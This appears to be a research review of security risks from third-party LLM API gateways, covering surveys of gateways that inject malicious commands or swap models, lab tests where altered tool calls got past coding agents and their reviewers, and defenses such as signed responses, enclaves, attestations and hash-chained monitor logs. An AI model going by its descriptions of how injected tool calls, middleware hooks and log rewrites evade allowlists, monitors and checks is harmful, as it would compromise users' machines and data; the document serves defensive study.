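The gateway's operator may not have been the thief, because gateways often buy access from other gateways. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a developer pays a reseller, the reseller uses an aggregator, and the aggregator sends requests through the gateway OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. The developer chooses only the reseller and usually cannot find out about the other companies.

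Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source programs. Liu and colleagues did not test enterprise or invitation-only gateways, so their results provide little evidence about services that a large company would buy under contract.

### Traffic that reached the researchers' decoys

Liu and colleagues also tested how an honest gateway could expose its customers. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups popular with gateway operators. People used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and it carried traffic from more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a gateway operator or someone else had reused it.

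The researchers then set up poorly secured gateways as decoys. Other gateways sent about 2 billion tokens of traffic through them. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. The people running those sessions probably didn't know the researchers' servers existed.

In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), Codex was running tools without asking the user for approval. A hostile operator in the researchers' place could have changed the commands that Codex ran on those users' machines. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers from this traffic. The sessions came from people whose requests reached badly secured gateways, so the share among Codex users in general may be much lower.

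### No confirmed injection at 20 gateways

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 paid gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They found candidates through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. They kept services that had an English interface, accepted individual customers paying by card or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. Half of the 20 charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more.

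The researchers sent the same requests to the official services for comparison. They repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later for 35 of the 36 combinations of gateway and model.

To look for injected code, the researchers requested programs and setup instructions from the gateways, then used an automated screen to check the replies for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text. The screen flagged 91 of the 3,332 replies collected over both rounds. The researchers read each flagged reply in context and judged them all harmless.

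If the replies were independent of each other, this result would put the rate of confirmed injections below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. It is much weaker evidence about individual gateways, because the researchers screened an average of 167 replies from each. A gateway that altered one reply in a thousand would have had about an 85% chance of altering none of those 167.

Some requests listed a harmless dummy tool but told the model not to call any tools. In the first round, four gateways returned calls to the dummy tool anyway, 30 in all, 24 of them from one gateway. The official services returned no such calls, and no gateway returned any in the second round.

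Wu and colleagues could not determine whether the gateways had added the calls, the model had ignored the restriction, or software had mistranslated a reply. In all three cases, the developer's remedy is to make the harness reject any call to a tool it has disabled, because sending the restriction to the model does not guarantee that the reply will comply.

### Answers that differ from the official model's

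Wu and colleagues also checked whether customers received the model they had paid for. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times, and measured the difference in accuracy as

*d* = *h*ₒ/*n*ₒ − *h*ᵣ/*n*ᵣ

Here *h* is the number of correct answers and *n* the number of scored answers, from the official service (*o*) or the gateway (*r*). Claude Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly through one low-price gateway and 100% through the official service, so *d* was 0.591.

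The researchers flagged gateways whose accuracy differed by more than chance would easily explain. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten low-price gateways and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence linking low prices to worse answers is suggestive but not conclusive.

A flag does not prove that a gateway used a cheaper model, because added instructions or different settings can also make answers worse. A gateway can also substitute a model without being flagged. In trials that mixed official answers with those of other models, the test always detected complete replacement but often missed partial replacement by a closely related model.

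The results also changed over time. Six gateways had a flag in both rounds, but seven of the 35 combinations gained or lost a flag. One gateway that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round, at the start of October, but fell about 25 percentage points behind it in the second. When asked the same question more than once, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. The gateway may have sent some requests to an older model.

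### Extra tokens with two possible explanations

Gateways usually charge by the token, and each reply includes the number of input tokens the request used. In Wu and colleagues' second round, five gateways reported roughly 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while two gateways reported 4,416 and another reported 4,418.

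A gateway might report more tokens because it added text to the request, such as its own system prompt. The model would then be following instructions that the customer did not write and could not read. Or the gateway might forward the request unchanged and report a higher number. The customer can calculate only the sum of the two effects:

*r* − *o* = *h* + *a*

Here *r* is the token count the gateway reports, *o* is the official count, *h* is the number of tokens in any hidden text, and *a* is any change the gateway made to the count. For a gateway that reported 4,416 tokens, *h* + *a* is 4,380. The gateway could have added a hidden prompt of 4,380 tokens and reported the count accurately, added no prompt and inflated the count by 4,380, or done some of both. Repeating the request would not distinguish these cases, because it would only give another sum of the same two unknowns.

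The three gateways in the example each reported 4,224 of the tokens as cached, meaning that the provider had recently processed the same text and could reuse the work. A long system prompt at the start of every request would produce this pattern. But the cached-token count also comes from the gateway, so it could be false too.

The largest surplus was about 59,500 tokens for a typical request to Claude Opus 5. Answers from that gateway mentioned disabled tools, as though the model were working inside a coding agent. A coding agent's instructions and tool descriptions can be long, so hidden text could plausibly explain this surplus, and it may be harmless.

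The bills also cannot show whether a model processed the extra tokens, because the gateway controls both the token count and the balance. Six gateways let customers look up their balance, and all six charged their listed prices for the tokens they reported. Only one of the six was among the five with large surpluses. Its reported tokens should have cost $1.20107, and it deducted $1.2011, which confirms that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The amount at stake was small, since cached tokens are cheap and made up about 17% of the bill. Hidden instructions could matter far more to an agent's user than the charge.

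A normal token count does not rule out added text, because a gateway could report the original count. Three gateways reported slightly fewer tokens than the official service for some requests. The model provider's record of the request could show what the provider received, but the provider would normally give that record to its customer, which is the gateway or another company further along the chain.

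### Why the two surveys do not conflict

Liu and colleagues found malicious injection at 9 of 428 gateways, or 2.1%, while Wu and colleagues confirmed none at 20. Suppose that 2.1% of all gateways inject malicious code and that a researcher picks 20 at random. The probability that the 20 include no injector is

(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

The researcher would therefore probably find none, even with a test that detected every injector. To have a 95% chance of including at least one injector, the researcher would need to test about 141 gateways.

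| Assumed share of gateways that inject | Chance that 20 random gateways include no injector |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 2.1% (9 of 428) | 65% |
| 3.6% (1 of 28, paid gateways only) | 48% |
| 10% | 12% |

Wu and colleagues tested only paid gateways, so the paid group is arguably the better comparison. But one case among 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

Neither team chose its gateways at random, so the 65% shows only that the results are compatible. Wu and colleagues' payment and language requirements would have excluded many sellers in the earlier study. The 2.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a particular gateway is malicious.

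The workloads also differed. Liu and colleagues ran an agent that carried credentials and executed commands, while Wu and colleagues sent separate requests, executed nothing and planted no credentials. An operator who wanted to take over agents might have attacked the agent and left the separate requests alone. Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rates with those of studies that used agents.

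### Altered replies in a laboratory

Surveys can find malicious gateways but are poor at measuring how well agents resist them, because so few gateways attack during a test. For *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, which first appeared in July, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead put an experimental gateway between models and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

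The researchers recorded normal runs on three software-repair tasks. They then replayed the model's replies, so that chance differences in its output would not affect the results, and changed one reply in each run to include a malicious tool call. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, leaking private data and tampering with the software a project depends on. Testing each call on all three tasks took 1,200 runs for each combination of settings. The researchers also compared four ways of altering the reply.

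A safeguard succeeded if it stopped the malicious call before the agent ran it.

| Added safeguard | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | Not reported |
| Allowlist of web domains and packages | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by a second model | 39.1–64.4% | 9.0–53.2% |

The ranges cover the four ways of altering a reply and, for model review, four reviewers. Fu and colleagues tested the added safeguards only with Claude Code.

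Without added safeguards, all four agents ran every malicious call, even in tests where the agent's own automatic review was on. The agents sent their review requests through the same gateway, so the review depended on the component it was supposed to guard against. Claude Code's planning mode, which is meant to be read-only, also failed to stop the calls. According to Fu and colleagues, the read-only restriction was an instruction to the model, and the malicious calls did not come from the model.

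The researchers connected the added reviewers directly to the models' providers, bypassing the gateway. This helped, but how much depended on the reviewer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked the fewest harmless calls. Qwen3.6-Plus blocked the most malicious calls for three of the four kinds of alteration. Kimi-2.7 Code blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones for two of the four kinds.

The agent's work might not reveal the attack to the user, because an agent could fix the bug the user had asked about and still run the attacker's command. In a separate comparison of four models in Claude Code, the altered replies reduced the share of successful tasks by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

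Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks for permission, because people's decisions would have affected the results. The 0% result therefore does not apply to users who review every action, and the study did not measure how many malicious calls they would refuse.

The percentages for the added safeguards may also differ in real use. The 1,200 runs reused the same three tasks, and the researchers tried each combination of task and malicious call only once per setting. They gave the four categories equal weight, though real attackers may prefer some over others. The review system did not send every kind of tool call to the second model, so some of the failures would have happened even with a better reviewer.

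### Checks on the user's side

Liu and colleagues also tested an allowlist, which blocked all 1,000 of their malicious commands and 1% of harmless ones. The choice of attacks probably explains most of the difference from Fu and colleagues' 31–44%. Liu and colleagues used commands that downloaded files from unlisted sites or installed unlisted packages, both of which an allowlist can detect. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' calls added bugs to a program, which need not involve any website or package. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew about the allowlist could get past it every time.

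An allowlist is still worth having because it takes little effort and stops the simplest attacks. Crosley suggests running it as a `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code that fails closed.

Another of Liu and colleagues' safeguards scored each tool call for unusual features. It flagged 89% of simple injections and about half of the more evasive ones, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 300 harmless calls a day would trigger about 20 false alarms, which a busy developer might soon stop reading.

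These checks estimate whether a tool call is dangerous but cannot establish whether the model wrote it. If a gateway changed the delivery address in an order for printer paper, the call would contain no suspicious command or unlisted package, and the client would have no original to compare it with. To verify the call, the client would need something outside the gateway's control, such as a reply signed by the provider or proof that the gateway runs in an enclave, as Xie and colleagues propose.

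A client with its own account at the provider could also send each request there and compare the replies. Wu and colleagues showed that this works for factual questions with known answers. It is less reliable for an agent's actions, because a model can respond to the same request with two different, equally sensible commands, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. A customer who sent every request directly to the provider would also have little reason to keep paying the gateway.

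Keeping records locally is more practical. Liu and colleagues' log stored each request and response, the gateway's address and a fingerprint of the raw response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, or 1.26 gigabytes per million entries. If a gateway turned out to be malicious, the developer could use the log to find the affected sessions and the commands they had received. The log would contain the responses the gateway passed on, but not what the model originally returned.

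### Copying that leaves the answer unchanged

A gateway or provider can copy a prompt and still return a good answer, so checking the answer won't detect the theft. Planting fake secrets in prompts can sometimes reveal it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos tested this method with fake secrets in two million prompts.

According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026 and found that attackers had stolen data from three companies that host models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request Dragos had sent during a few short periods in late October. Dragos sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but its evidence is strong because each stolen key had appeared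 in only one request to one provider.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. Some of the keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers had copied requests as they arrived, in which case a promise to delete them afterward would not have helped.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenRouter has since dropped three providers. OpenRouter says its systems were not breached. Neither company has named the providers, so the three that OpenRouter dropped may not be the three that were found to be hacked. Even an honest gateway can expose a customer's data by sending a request to a compromised provider, and the customer may not know which provider handled it.

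Planted secrets can confirm a theft but cannot rule one out, because a thief may ignore them or wait before using them. Developers can limit the damage by keeping passwords and keys out of the files and messages an agent reads, and by replacing any that have passed through a gateway they no longer trust. If an agent needs a key for its work, the key should grant only the access that work requires.

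A company can also run its own gateway, which removes the unknown operator but makes the company responsible for the software's flaws. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, published in August 2026, that let any authenticated user of a gateway obtain the provider keys stored there. LiteLLM had released fixes earlier that month, but companies running their own gateways still had to install one.

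## Signed responses and verifiable gateways

When a tool call arrives through a gateway, the user's machine has no evidence that the model wrote it. In 2026, two research teams designed systems to provide that evidence. In sign-c, from May, the model's provider signs the parts of a reply that an agent will carry out, and a program on the user's machine checks the signature. In AEGIS, from June, the part of the gateway that handles readable messages runs in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Before sending anything, the user's machine checks which code the enclave is running.

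### How sign-c protects a tool call

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewriting the Response Path* that a gateway could make a coding agent's work less secure while the work still passed its tests. They argue that users let a gateway read their messages to route them, but never agree to let it change what the agent does. With sign-c, the gateway can still read messages, but the user can detect changes to tool calls.

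The system relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to calculate a code from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid code for a different message.

Suppose an office uses an agent to order printer paper through a third-party gateway.

1. The agent sends a request. A local program, called a shim, signs the request and passes it to the gateway.
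2. The gateway reads which model the office wants and forwards the request. A signing component at the provider checks the shim's signature.
3. The model returns a call to the ordering tool with the delivery address 12 Mill Road. The signing component signs the tool call.
4. The gateway passes the reply to the shim.
5. The shim checks the signature against the tool call it received. If they match, the agent places the order. If the gateway has changed the address, they do not match, and the shim discards the reply before the agent can act on it.

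The signature covers

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn, *q* is the request, and *c* is the part of the reply that the agent will execute. The function *κ* puts each of these into a standard form, and *H* calculates a hash, which changes if the data changes. The gateway cannot reuse a genuine tool call from last week's order, because the signature includes the session and turn, or attach the call to a different request, because the signature also includes the request.

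The standard form of a reply contains the reason the model stopped and the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and inputs. It leaves out the token counts and the text that the user reads. A gateway could therefore change the sentence "Your paper will arrive on Tuesday", or report unexplained extra tokens like those Wu and colleagues found, without invalidating the signature.

### Why a signature on the whole message fails

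Honest gateways often reformat messages. These two sets of tool inputs mean the same thing:

- `{"item": "paper", "boxes": 10}`
- `{"boxes":10,"item":"paper"}`

Two versions of a reply can have the same content but different characters. A signature on the exact characters of one version would be invalid for the other, so the user's machine would reject a reply that nobody had tampered with. To avoid this, sign-c converts both versions to the same standard form before calculating the hash. The hash would still change if a gateway altered the content, for example by changing 10 boxes to 100.

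Luo and colleagues compared signatures that covered different parts of a reply, using 439 pairs of original and altered replies. Signatures that left out the executable fields caught none of the changes. Signatures that also covered the model's text rejected every legitimate reply in which the gateway had reformatted that text. Signatures that covered only the executable fields, in a standard form, caught every change and rejected no legitimate replies.

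Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, instead has the provider sign the exact bytes of its reply. Flores argues that otherwise two programs might check different parts of a reply, so that one accepts a signature the other rejects. This risk is real, but a signature on exact bytes would fail if a gateway reordered fields or converted formats. Sign-c is more practical for agents that use such gateways.

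Flores's text is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The IETF's record for an earlier version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), lists it as an individual submission.

### How the user notices a missing signature

A hostile gateway could remove the signature and pass on an altered reply as though the provider had never signed it. To prevent this, the shim stores the provider's public key in advance, along with a rule to reject any unsigned reply from that provider. The gateway can still block replies, but the user would notice that the agent had stopped working.

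The key and the rule have to reach the shim by a route the gateway does not control. If the user's machine can connect directly to the provider, the shim can download them from the provider's website. If all traffic has to pass through the gateway, the shim's installer has to include them. The user then has to trust whoever supplied the installer, so getting the shim from the gateway's seller would defeat its purpose.

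Luo and colleagues compare sign-c to DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), an email standard. An email passes through mail servers that neither the sender nor the reader controls. Under DKIM, the sender's domain signs selected parts of the message, and the recipient's mail server checks the signature with a key that the domain publishes. The servers in between can read and forward the message but cannot change the signed parts undetected.

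DKIM would need changes to work for tool calls, because it tolerates some harmless reformatting of emails but not the reordering of fields in a tool call. A missing DKIM signature does not prove anyone removed it, because many senders never sign. A separate email standard, DMARC, lets a domain publish what recipients should do when checks fail. The rule stored in the shim does a similar job. Flores's draft follows DMARC more closely, since the provider declares in its domain records whether it signs all its replies.

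### Test results for sign-c

Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source gateway, using their own signing component in place of a provider's. The shim rejected every altered reply and none of the 694 unaltered ones. With that sample size, the false rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or roughly one false rejection a day for an agent making 300 calls a day.

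The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not gateways that reassemble streamed replies or convert them from one provider's format to another's. False rejections may therefore be more common at gateways that do more than forward messages.

sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the median wait for the model. The percentage is so small partly because the model took almost 18 seconds to respond. If it had taken one second, the overhead would have been about 0.3%, which few users would notice.

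The shim can detect an altered reply but cannot recover the original, so a hostile gateway can still disrupt the agent's work. In one set of tests, an agent protected by sign-c completed an average of 80.9% of its tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack. None of the attacker's actions succeeded.

Some agents run code that the model writes in the ordinary text of its reply. The tested version of sign-c does not protect that code, though Luo and colleagues say developers could extend the standard form to include it. They also describe optional encryption between the shim and the signing component, which lets the gateway read only the fields it needs for routing. Without this encryption, a gateway could still copy passwords from the conversation.

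### How AEGIS checks a gateway before sending

sign-c depends on providers adding signatures. Xie and colleagues argue that gateway operators and their customers cannot count on this, so AEGIS requires no change from the provider.

AEGIS divides the gateway into the operator's ordinary server and an enclave. The server handles accounts, billing and scheduling. The enclave receives the user's encrypted connection, passes messages on unchanged, and holds a fixed list of providers' addresses. Before first use, the operator and the user establish which code the enclave should run.

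1. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions, together with a hash of the finished program. It signs a statement linking them and records the statement in a public log from which nobody can quietly remove entries.
2. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the source code.
3. The user builds the program from the source and confirms that it has the published hash.
4. A local program on the user's machine checks the entry in the log and stores the hash.

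The local program then checks the enclave at the start of each session.

1. It sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation, here a statement signed by the hardware that gives the hash of the running code. The statement also contains the random number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection.
3. The local program compares all three with the values it expects. It sends the user's request only if they match.

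The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The certificate's hash confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave rather than at the operator's ordinary server.

For each request, the operator's server selects an account and specifies a provider. The enclave looks up the provider's address in its own list, so the operator cannot redirect the message to another server. The enclave reports token counts to the operator for billing, but not the messages.

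Checking before sending protects secrets in the request, because a gateway that fails the check never receives them. It also suits streamed replies, which an agent may start acting on before they are complete. In AEGIS, every part of the reply travels through the connection the local program has already checked. In sign-c, by contrast, the signature includes the reason the model stopped, so the shim has to hold back tool calls until the reply is complete.

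The operator can still see the size and timing of messages. Xie and colleagues warn that other researchers have reconstructed parts of streamed replies from this information. An enclave could hide it by padding messages to standard sizes, but AEGIS does not do this yet.

### A gateway small enough to audit

The hash identifies the code in the enclave but does not show that it is safe. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the message-handling code to 851 lines in five files. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434 because it runs more gateway functions inside the enclave.

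To test whether users could realistically audit the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small version of it and had two coding agents look for them. Claude Code found all ten. Codex missed two: a mismatch in a destination's address and a fault that let the operator's server control which model the request named. Neither agent reported a fault in the clean version.

These results are encouraging but based on very few faults. An agent that finds eight of ten planted faults might have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. A malicious author would also try to hide a fault, which could make it harder to find than these. The public log helps because all users can check that they have approved the same program, and one person who finds a fault can warn the rest.

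AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same code running outside an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounts for 2.0. The overhead rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Agents such as Codex send the whole conversation with every request, so their overhead would grow during a long session, though it would usually remain small compared with the model's response time.

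### How the two systems compare

| | sign-c | AEGIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must cooperate | The provider and the user | The gateway's operator and the user |
| What a successful check proves | The holder of the provider's key signed this tool call in answer to this request | The gateway is running the code that the user approved |
| What the user must assume | The provider is honest and protects its key; the shim has the right key and signing rule | The provider is honest; the enclave hardware is secure; the audit missed no serious fault |
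| What the gateway can still change | The text the user reads, and token counts | Which account and approved provider it uses |
| What the gateway's operator can read | The whole conversation, unless the user adds encryption | The size and timing of messages, and token counts |

AEGIS protects more of the conversation and can work with today's providers. Its main drawback is that the gateway can no longer convert or edit messages. sign-c still allows the gateway to do some converting and editing, and does not require the user to trust the gateway's code.

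A dishonest provider could defeat both systems. If the provider itself added a harmful tool call, it could sign the call with its real key, and the shim would accept it. AEGIS would deliver the same call unchanged. A signature at least leaves the user with evidence, since a provider can deny an unsigned false claim more easily than a signed one, as Flores points out. Flores's signature would cover the model's name, but sign-c's does not, so sign-c's could not prove that a provider had claimed to use a better model than it did. AEGIS checks a live connection and leaves no signed receipt that the user could show to someone else, although Xie and colleagues say an operator could add one.

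A flawed program also passes the hardware check if it is the version the user approved. A user who had relied on Codex's review might have approved a version of AEGIS with one of the two faults Codex missed. The hardware would then have confirmed, accurately, that the enclave was running the approved code. sign-c has a similar weakness in its standard form. If providers introduced a new executable field and nobody added it to that form, a gateway could change the field without affecting the signature. Developers would have to keep the form up to date as agents gain new kinds of tools.

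Neither system detects a hook that changes the reply after verification, because their local programs finish checking before the harness receives the reply. A Claude Code hook could replace 12 Mill Road with another address just before the ordering tool runs. The harness could check the signature again at that point, but hostile middleware in the same process could disable the second check. If the ordering tool ran on another machine, it could verify the provider's signature itself, but it would then also reject harmless changes, such as a correction a person made while approving the order.

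### Redaction and other permitted changes

A guardrail that removes personal data has to change messages. Wu and colleagues note that gateways also convert formats, reuse stored answers and switch to a fallback model that the customer has accepted. A check that only detects whether a message has changed cannot distinguish these services from tampering.

The gateway cannot redact anything with AEGIS. With sign-c, it can remove a phone number from the text the user reads, but removing one from a tool call invalidates the signature. If sign-c's encryption is turned on, the gateway cannot find the number.

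A company can avoid the conflict by redacting messages before the shim signs them or AEGIS's local program encrypts them. It could do this with middleware on each employee's machine, but employees might be able to turn that off. It could instead run its own gateway, with the redactor and the verifying program on the same server, and send messages from there to a third-party gateway. The company would then not have to trust the third party, although employees would have to trust the company's server.

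Other researchers have designed ways to record permitted changes. In Guan's AEX, each service that changes a message signs a receipt. For example, if a customer writes "Ana can't log in. Call 555-0142." and a service removes the phone number, that service signs a receipt for the change.

1. The client sends the message and specifies which parts of the request the record must cover.
2. The company's redactor replaces the number with "[PHONE]". It signs a receipt with hashes of the request before and after the change, and the name of the policy it applied.
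3. The service that returns the reply signs a final record, which contains the receipt and a hash of the reply.
4. The client confirms that the receipts lead without a gap from its original request to the one the service executed, and that it trusts everyone who signed.

AEX can record changes to replies in the same way. The client can check the receipts without the unredacted reply, so the redactor can keep it private.

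The receipts identify who changed a message, but Guan states that AEX cannot prove that the change was correct or as small as possible. If the client trusts a redactor that also alters a delivery address, the receipts will still be valid. Guan also warns that people can sometimes guess predictable text from its hash. For example, there are few enough possible phone numbers that a hash of the original message might help someone recover the one that the redactor removed.

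Guan tested a prototype with a simulated provider on one machine. All 100 measured runs passed verification, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of reply.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) puts more of the gateway inside an enclave, so that it can choose providers and convert formats. The client gives the gateway a contract that lists the permitted providers, models and addresses, the conditions for switching between them, the maximum number of attempts, and the prices. For example, a contract might require the gateway to start with provider A and use provider B only if A times out.

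| What the gateway did | Client's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| A answered | Accept |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accept |
| B answered without an attempt at A | Reject |
| A timed out, then a server at an unlisted address answered in B's name | Reject |

At the end, the enclave signs a record of each attempt, the token counts that the provider reported, and a hash of the reply. This is stronger than a receipt because the client can verify the change itself by repeating the conversion on its own copy of the request and comparing the result with the record. The same approach could work for a redactor that follows a fixed pattern, but not for one that uses a model whose output varies.

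The record could also help explain bills like those Wu and colleagues examined, because it includes the provider's own token count. A gateway's operator could not then inflate the count without being detected.

Xie and colleagues object to converting messages inside an enclave because an attestation of code that changes messages proves only that the code ran, not that the client's exact request reached the provider. The client's own calculation answers part of this objection for requests, but a larger program must still be audited. Wang and Tian's prototype has completed 30 live requests, each with a single permitted route.

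Flores's draft is more lenient. The provider signs a hash of the request it received, and the client reports any difference from what it sent but doesn't reject the reply. Flores reasons that gateways often have legitimate reasons to add instructions, tools or safety text. But a company gateway that added one line to every request would cause a warning every time, and users would soon ignore the warnings. An agent could reasonably be stricter about tool calls than text, and reject any change to a tool's inputs unless someone the user trusts has signed a receipt for it.

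### Signatures from model providers

No major provider appears to sign its replies in a way that users can verify. In May, Luo and colleagues found none that did, and in August, Flores wrote that the recipient of a reply cannot establish which model produced it. Anthropic's check on returned reasoning does not let a user verify a tool call when it arrives.

Google's Gemini 3 uses "thought signatures", which a harness has to return when a task requires several rounds of tool calls. In *Gemini 3 "Thought signature is not valid"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that requests through OpenRouter kept failing because the signature was missing from the gateway's replies. This is only one person's account, but sign-c could have a similar problem, because the shim would reject every reply if an honest gateway dropped a signature field it did not recognise.

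At least one smaller provider already offers signatures that users can check. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, its EigenAI service signs every response, and the signature covers the model's name, the prompt and the entire output. A gateway that redacted a phone number from the output would therefore invalidate the signature.

Luo and colleagues estimate that a provider would need one pair of keys and one signature per reply, which it could send in an extra header. Computing the signature takes about 57 millionths of a second. A provider could start without waiting for its competitors, because each signature protects only that provider's users. Cost therefore probably does not explain why the large providers have not adopted signatures. They may see little reason to make unauthorised resellers safer to use, though signatures would also protect customers who connect through their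 own company's gateway.

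## Logs, release checks and outside audits of monitors

A provider's signature lets a user verify one tool call, but verifying a monitor (such as a guardrail, logger or gateway that checks what an agent does) takes more evidence. The evidence must show that the monitor is the approved code, was running at the time and received everything the agent did, and that nobody has changed its record since. A company could run the logger it reviewed and keep the records unaltered, yet miss half of an agent's actions because the agent used a tool the logger doesn't cover.

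### Package attestations

For monitors distributed as Python packages, PyPI lets the project publish an attestation with each file. This is a signed statement that gives the file's hash and identifies the code repository and build workflow that published it. The build system gets a new signing key for each release by proving which workflow it is running, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A user's software can check that the hash matches the downloaded file and that the repository is the expected one.

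An attestation is evidence of where a file came from, but not that its code is safe. Attestations would have helped more in some of the three package compromises of 2026 than in others.

| Compromise | What an attestation check would have shown |
| --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, March | No attestation, because the attackers uploaded the files directly. This would have been a warning only if LiteLLM normally published attestations and users required them |
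| LiteLLM, October | A valid attestation, because LiteLLM's own system built and published the malicious version |
| Microsoft, November | No attestation, but the last clean version had none either |

In the Microsoft case, SafeDep concluded that users had no cryptographic way to distinguish Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's. They could more simply have noticed that each malicious version had only an installable package, whereas every version from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 also had a source archive. SafeDep also reports that in May, someone used a stolen credential to publish three malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask, but it found no evidence linking the two attacks. If Microsoft had attested all its releases, users who required attestations could have rejected the durabletask versions too.

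*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, recommends comparing a downloaded package with its public source code. This comparison would have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, because the public source was clean. The post also recommends PyPI's trusted publishing, which accepts releases from a named build workflow instead of from anyone with a stored password. It says trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and prevents a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package.

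That claim is too strong, since the October attacker used two engineers' stolen credentials to publish through LiteLLM's own build system. Mozilla.ai also offers a competitor to LiteLLM. Trusted publishing is still a clear improvement, because an attacker has to go through the build system, which leaves records. An attestation can also help investigators find the exact version of the source used to build a malicious file.

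A package attestation describes a file at the time of its release, not the program now running on a company's server. Malicious code from another package could alter the monitor after it starts. A hardware attestation from an enclave comes closer to describing the running program, but the company would have to run its monitor inside the enclave.

A company can find out whether a monitor was running by having it write a short log entry every minute, even when the agent is idle. A missing entry means that the monitor stopped or lost contact with its log. However, a monitor with a reversed condition would keep writing entries while letting the wrong actions through. A better test is to send harmless actions that the monitor should block, at irregular times, and record whether it blocks them.

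### A log that reveals later changes

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can change an entry without leaving a trace. A hash-chained log makes such changes easier to detect by storing a hash with each entry:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ)

Each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it, and so on everything earlier in the log.

Suppose a gateway logs three refunds by a customer-service agent, of £20, £450 and £30. To keep the arithmetic short, let

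*H*(*h*, *e*) = (31*h* + *e*) mod 997

where *e* is the amount and "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from *h*₀ = 7.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £20 | 31 × 7 + 20 = 237 | 237 |
| 2 | £450 | 31 × 237 + 450 = 7,797 | 818 |
| 3 | £30 | 31 × 818 + 30 = 25,388 | 463 |

An intruder changes the second entry to £45. When an auditor repeats the calculation, the second hash comes to 413, not the stored 818. If the intruder also replaces 818 with 413, the third hash comes to 869, not the stored 463. Deleting the second entry would also be detected, because the third hash would then come to 398. The auditor learns that someone changed the log and roughly where, but not who changed it or what the original amount was.

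This small function is far too weak for real use. For example, a refund of £1,447 would give the same second hash as one of £450. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which finding two inputs with the same hash is thought to be infeasible.

Even with a strong function, an intruder can rebuild the chain. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so the intruder can change the amount to £45, store 413 and 869 as the new hashes, and leave a log that passes every check. To detect this, someone else must hold a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor received 463 on the evening of the refunds and the same log now ends in 869, it has been altered. The copy also reveals whether someone has removed the last entries, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still consistent. If the company sends the auditor the latest hash every hour, an intruder has at most an hour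 to rewrite new entries undetected.

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the gateway wrote it. Suppose hostile middleware makes the agent refund £450 but reports £45 to the logger. The hashes are computed from the false entry and the auditor receives the last one, so all later checks succeed. To detect the false amount, the auditor would need another record, such as the company's bank statement. A bug can have the same effect, like the one that let agents change Inspect's logged copy of earlier messages. The chain also stays intact if an action never reaches the logger.

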